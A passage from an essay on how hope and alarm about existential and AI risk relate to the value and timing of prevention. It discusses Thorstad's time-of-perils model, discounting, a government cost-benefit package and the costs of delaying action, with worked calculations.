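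We can't predict the result of such a test from those climate experiments. Most people have heard about climate change for decades and know some ways to cut their own emissions. Many have no settled view about AI risk, so a message might sway them more easily, but they have less idea what to do about it. Much of the work on AI safety also falls to engineers, executives and officials, whom those experiments barely covered.

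### Who gains from hope and alarm

AI companies benefit if people believe the risks are serious but careful companies can solve them, because this justifies continuing to build. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so its business depends on his believing that somebody can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when his September essay appeared. Warnings can also attract investors, because a product that might take over the internet sounds valuable.

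Campaigners have interests too. MIRI, for example, held a fundraiser in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A group that warns of extinction gets more attention and donations if the danger seems large, but it also needs people to think the danger is preventable, because few would donate if they thought extinction was inevitable.

These motives are reasons to give less weight to unsupported claims from either side, but they don't show who is right. Whether safety needs one extra year or many depends on how well methods that work on today's models carry over to stronger ones, which Anthropic's share sale doesn't affect. Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. For example, Pachocki's admission that no lab had solved alignment well enough gave regulators a reason to restrain his own employer.

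## How the chance of success should affect effort and timing

Hope and alarm may change how hard people work, but neither is a guide to how hard they should work. That depends on how much more effort would raise the chance of success, and on how valuable success would be. The current chance of success is only a limited guide. A project with a 90% chance may not need more money, while one good grant might raise another project's chance from 5% to 15%.

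### Where extra work moves the odds most

In an election, another thousand volunteers matter most when the polls are close. They make little difference to a party heading for a landslide, or to one that hardly anybody supports. Many projects follow a similar S-shaped pattern, which the logistic curve describes:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *x* is the amount of effort, *m* is the amount that gives an even chance, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The gain from a little more effort is the slope of the curve, which is *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*). At even odds, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. At a 5% or a 95% chance it is 0.0475, so the same small effort achieves about a fifth as much. An optimist who puts the chance at 95% and a pessimist who puts it at 5% therefore have equally good reason to do a little more. (The log odds, Yudkowsky's measure of dignity,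 rise by the same amount everywhere on the curve.)

The slope describes only the effect of small additions of work, so it can make a large programme look worse than it is. Suppose each year of work triples the odds of success, starting from a 5% chance. The first year raises the chance to about 14%, the second to 32% and the third to 59%. Someone who judged the programme by its first year might give up before the most productive years.

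The value of more effort also depends on the reasons behind an estimate. A person might say 50% because she thinks the problem is finely balanced, in which case more work helps a lot. Or she might think the problem is equally likely to be hopeless or certain to be solved by others, in which case more work achieves nothing. A 5% estimate could mean a 10% chance that the problem is finely balanced and a 90% chance that it is hopeless. The expected gain from a little more effort is then about half what the curve gives for a plain 5%. All of that gain comes from the case where the problem is finely balanced, so she should choose work that would help in that case.

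A low chance of success can also be a sign that a problem is neglected. Suppose solving a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, and returns are logarithmic, so that each of the roughly 20 doublings in that range adds five percentage points to the chance of success. If the world plans to spend $2 million, the chance is 5%, and another $2 million would add five points. If it plans to spend $1 billion, the chance is about 50%, and adding five points would take another $1 billion. An extra dollar therefore raises the chance of success about 500 times as much at 5% as at 50%, the opposite of what the logistic curve implies. The logistic curve suits problems that people understand well enough to tell how close they are to a solution, and logarithmic returns are a better fit when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

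Both models treat success as all or nothing. This describes climate change poorly, because each tenth of a degree of warming matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it also describes humanity's long-term future poorly, because the values and institutions that people lock in this century could make a surviving civilisation much better or worse.

### When a higher risk makes prevention less valuable

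The value of success may depend on the odds of surviving later centuries. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, surviving this one gains only a short future. Using a model developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that higher estimates of existential risk can therefore lower the value of reducing it.

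In the model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If people survive this century, they get its value and then face the same prospects again. Surviving is therefore worth *v* + *V*, which simplifies to *v* ÷ *r*. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. Multiplying the two gives the value of the measure:

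*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Cutting the risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. At a 20% risk, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At a 0.2% risk, cutting it by a tenth adds only 0.02 points, but survival is worth 500 centuries, so both cuts are worth a tenth of a century.

That is still a great deal, equivalent to ten years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad was arguing against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, so that even a tiny reduction does more good than helping the poor. In this model, assuming a steady population of 8 billion, cutting the risk by one trillionth of its level is worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

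Under other assumptions, pessimism weakens the case for prevention. If a measure removes one percentage point of risk, rather than a fixed proportion, it is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when the risk is 2%. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, also considers centuries that grow in value. If the growth is linear, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at a 20% risk and 50*v* at 0.2%. Growth makes prevention more valuable at both risk levels, but it adds less at the higher one because people are less likely to survive long enough to benefit.

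Longer-lasting measures don't help the pessimist much either. At a 20% risk per century, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about 0.56*v*. Most measures wouldn't last nearly that long. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to measures that last a few years, such as a law that the next government repeals.

The model also leaves out the cost of a given cut. The EA Forum post *Existential risk* suggests that a risk may be high because few people have worked on it, in which case the same money could buy a bigger cut. So although the cancellation shows that a given proportional cut is no more valuable when the risk is high, a dollar spent on a high risk may still achieve more.

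### The time of perils

The simple model gives pessimistic results mostly because it assumes that the risk never falls. Many people who worry about existential risk believe instead that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilisations that invent the power to destroy themselves and either learn to control that power or perish.

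Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. But surviving is now worth 1,000 centuries, so the cut is worth 20*v*, compared with 0.1*v* before. The result depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world becomes afterwards. Thorstad's formula gives these values for the same cut:

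| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and they can expect a long, happy life if they survive, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

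If the time of perils is short, pessimism can again strengthen the case for prevention. Nearly all the value of a proportional cut in risk comes from the increase in the chance of reaching safety. That increase is proportional to *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), where *r* is the risk per century and *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. If there is only one, the cut becomes more valuable as the risk rises. If there are two, its value follows *r* × (1 − *r*), as on the logistic curve, and peaks at a 50% risk. With *N* centuries the peak is at 1 ÷ *N*, so in a five-century time of perils, raising the risk estimate above 20% a century weakens the case. Among people who think the risk is high, Thorstad's paradox therefore applies only to those who expect it to last.

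Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will end soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful. He considers three reasons people have given for expecting safety anyway and finds them all too weak.

One argument that catastrophic risk will fall is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting or by caring more about future generations. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people. If a country that size takes too little care because it considers only its own citizens, a world government would have less than seven times as much reason to act. Compared with a country that has 5% of the world's people, it would have 20 times as much. By comparison, cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% requires a 200-fold fall.

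Another argument for the time of perils comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies take more care as they get richer because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this argument is among the best. However, the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame technologies such as engineered pathogens. The model also assumes that societies will spend the best possible amount on safety, but pessimists say they spend far too little.

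Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 overall. A colony on Mars might not stop a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease that had overwhelmed Earth.

Thorstad set aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils if one well-behaved system had enough power to control the other dangers. Many people who believe the time of perils hypothesis rely on this argument, so leaving it out is a large gap, though he openly acknowledges the omission in his paper.

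*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects to treating the risk as constant. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI might be a danger that occurs only once. Nobody knows the rate of the continuing dangers either, and this uncertainty greatly affects estimates of long-term survival. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01%, it has a 37% chance. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, which is half the chance at the lower rate but thousands of times the chance at the higher one. If humanity does last that long, the lower of the two rates was almost certainly correct.

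The time of perils can therefore matter a lot even if it is unlikely. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after a single dangerous century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times its value in the simple model.

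This is a good reply, but it replaces one guess with another. The essay describes the 5 to 10% as a subjective judgement, and the hypothesis requires a short dangerous period, a huge fall in risk, and then safety for many thousands of years. A sceptic who gave that combination a 0.1% chance would again get an expected value of about 0.12*v*. The 20*v* also counts only if the same measure works in the world where safety is possible, and not just in worlds that are doomed anyway.

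### Discounting and impatience

In a related argument from economics, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how extinction risk affects people who care about their descendants. Such people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't protect against everyone dying at once. So the higher they think the risk of extinction is, the more they should prefer benefits now to benefits later. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, a benefit due in 50 years keeps 95% of its value, and at 1% it keeps about 60%.

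Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger of extinction can reduce the incentive to prevent it. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure would work, because lowering the risk also gives them more reason to care about the future. But that exception covers most of the relevant decisions, since nobody should pay for a measure they expect to fail. Their model is better at explaining why frightened people might neglect slow investments such as education. It also supports conditional optimism, because a warning about extinction gives people more reason to act if it comes with a measure that could reduce the risk.

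According to Vanderbilt University, where he teaches, Thorstad thinks people who consider it very important to reduce existential risk would do well to stop arguing that the risk is already high. This is reasonable advice for someone whose whole case for reducing the risk depends on a long future and who rejects the time of perils hypothesis, but it is bad advice for anyone concerned with people alive now.

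### Counting the people now alive

Most people would object to a nuclear war because it would kill them and their families. If the goal is to prevent those deaths, the benefit of halving the risk depends on how high the risk is. Preventing a death this decade saves roughly the rest of that person's life, and even a 20% risk per century reduces those remaining years only slightly. Halving a 2% risk therefore saves about ten times as many expected years of life as halving a 0.2% risk.

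Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

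They then consider a package that includes new vaccines, monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, taking missiles off high alert and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people.

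US agencies compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one expected life. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, well over the cost of the package. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

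The estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part, because they offer it as a plausible minimum rather than deriving it from evidence about each measure. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even if it cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 3% of the estimated 1.85% risk. If the true risk is only a tenth as high, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe. They also assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, an assumption that depends on disputed estimates of nuclear winter.

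The case for pandemic spending is stronger because it doesn't depend on the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the package costs. Pandemics that severe have come about once a century, so this would prevent one in five.

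Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on the far future. One reason is that a government that put the loss of future generations above almost everything else would have to cut pensions and health care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the far future, and would let people who disagree about future generations or the time of perils hypothesis support the same budget.

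### What a delay costs

A measure can be well worth its cost without being urgent. Urgency depends on what people lose by starting later. Suppose a continuing danger has a 0.5% chance of causing disaster each year, which is at the high end of the estimates Shulman and Thornley cite for nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and that some measure would halve it. The chance of disaster over ten years is

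- without the measure: 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%
- with the measure: 1 − 0.9975¹⁰ = 2.5%

Waiting ten years to adopt it therefore adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk, or roughly a quarter of a point a year. If the yearly risk is 0.02%, at the low end of the estimates, the same delay adds only 0.1 points. Someone's overall optimism about nuclear war affects the calculation only through the yearly risk and how much of it the measure would remove.

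The calculation is different for a danger that has not yet arrived. If an asteroid is due in 60 years and a deflection mission takes 20, the mission can start at any time in the next 40 years and still be finished in time. When the date is uncertain, delay starts to reduce the chance of success sooner. Suppose a dangerous technology is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 20 years from now, and the defence against it takes 12 years to build. If work starts today, the defence has an 80% chance of being ready in time. Each year of delay lowers that chance by ten percentage points, even though the danger is at least a decade away. Work that takes a long time, such as training specialists or negotiating a treaty, may therefore have to start while the threat still looks remote.

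Waiting has advantages too, because people may learn which measures work. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion up front and has an even chance of working. If it works, it prevents $3 billion of expected harm a year. A two-year study could show whether it works before anyone spends the money. Waiting gives up 0.5 × 2 × $3 billion, or $3 billion, in expected benefits and avoids 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 billion, in expected waste, so it is better to wait. If a working programme would prevent $6 billion of expected harm a year instead, waiting would give up $6 billion in expected benefits to avoid the same $5 billion of waste, so it would be better to start now.

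Irreversible harm makes waiting less attractive. A government can cancel a programme that turns out to be useless, but as Growiec and Prettner point out, nobody can revise their beliefs after an extinction. The catastrophe itself may also be the only evidence that would convince a sceptic. But some precautions are also hard to reverse. A government that commits itself to the wrong technology may be unable to afford the right one, and abandoning a useful technology could lead to deaths.

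Governments can usually act in stages instead of doing everything now or nothing at all. They can start with measures that are cheap or easy to undo, and those that take longest to prepare, while research continues on the rest. The Montreal negotiators did something like this in 1987, when they combined modest first cuts with regular reviews of the science.
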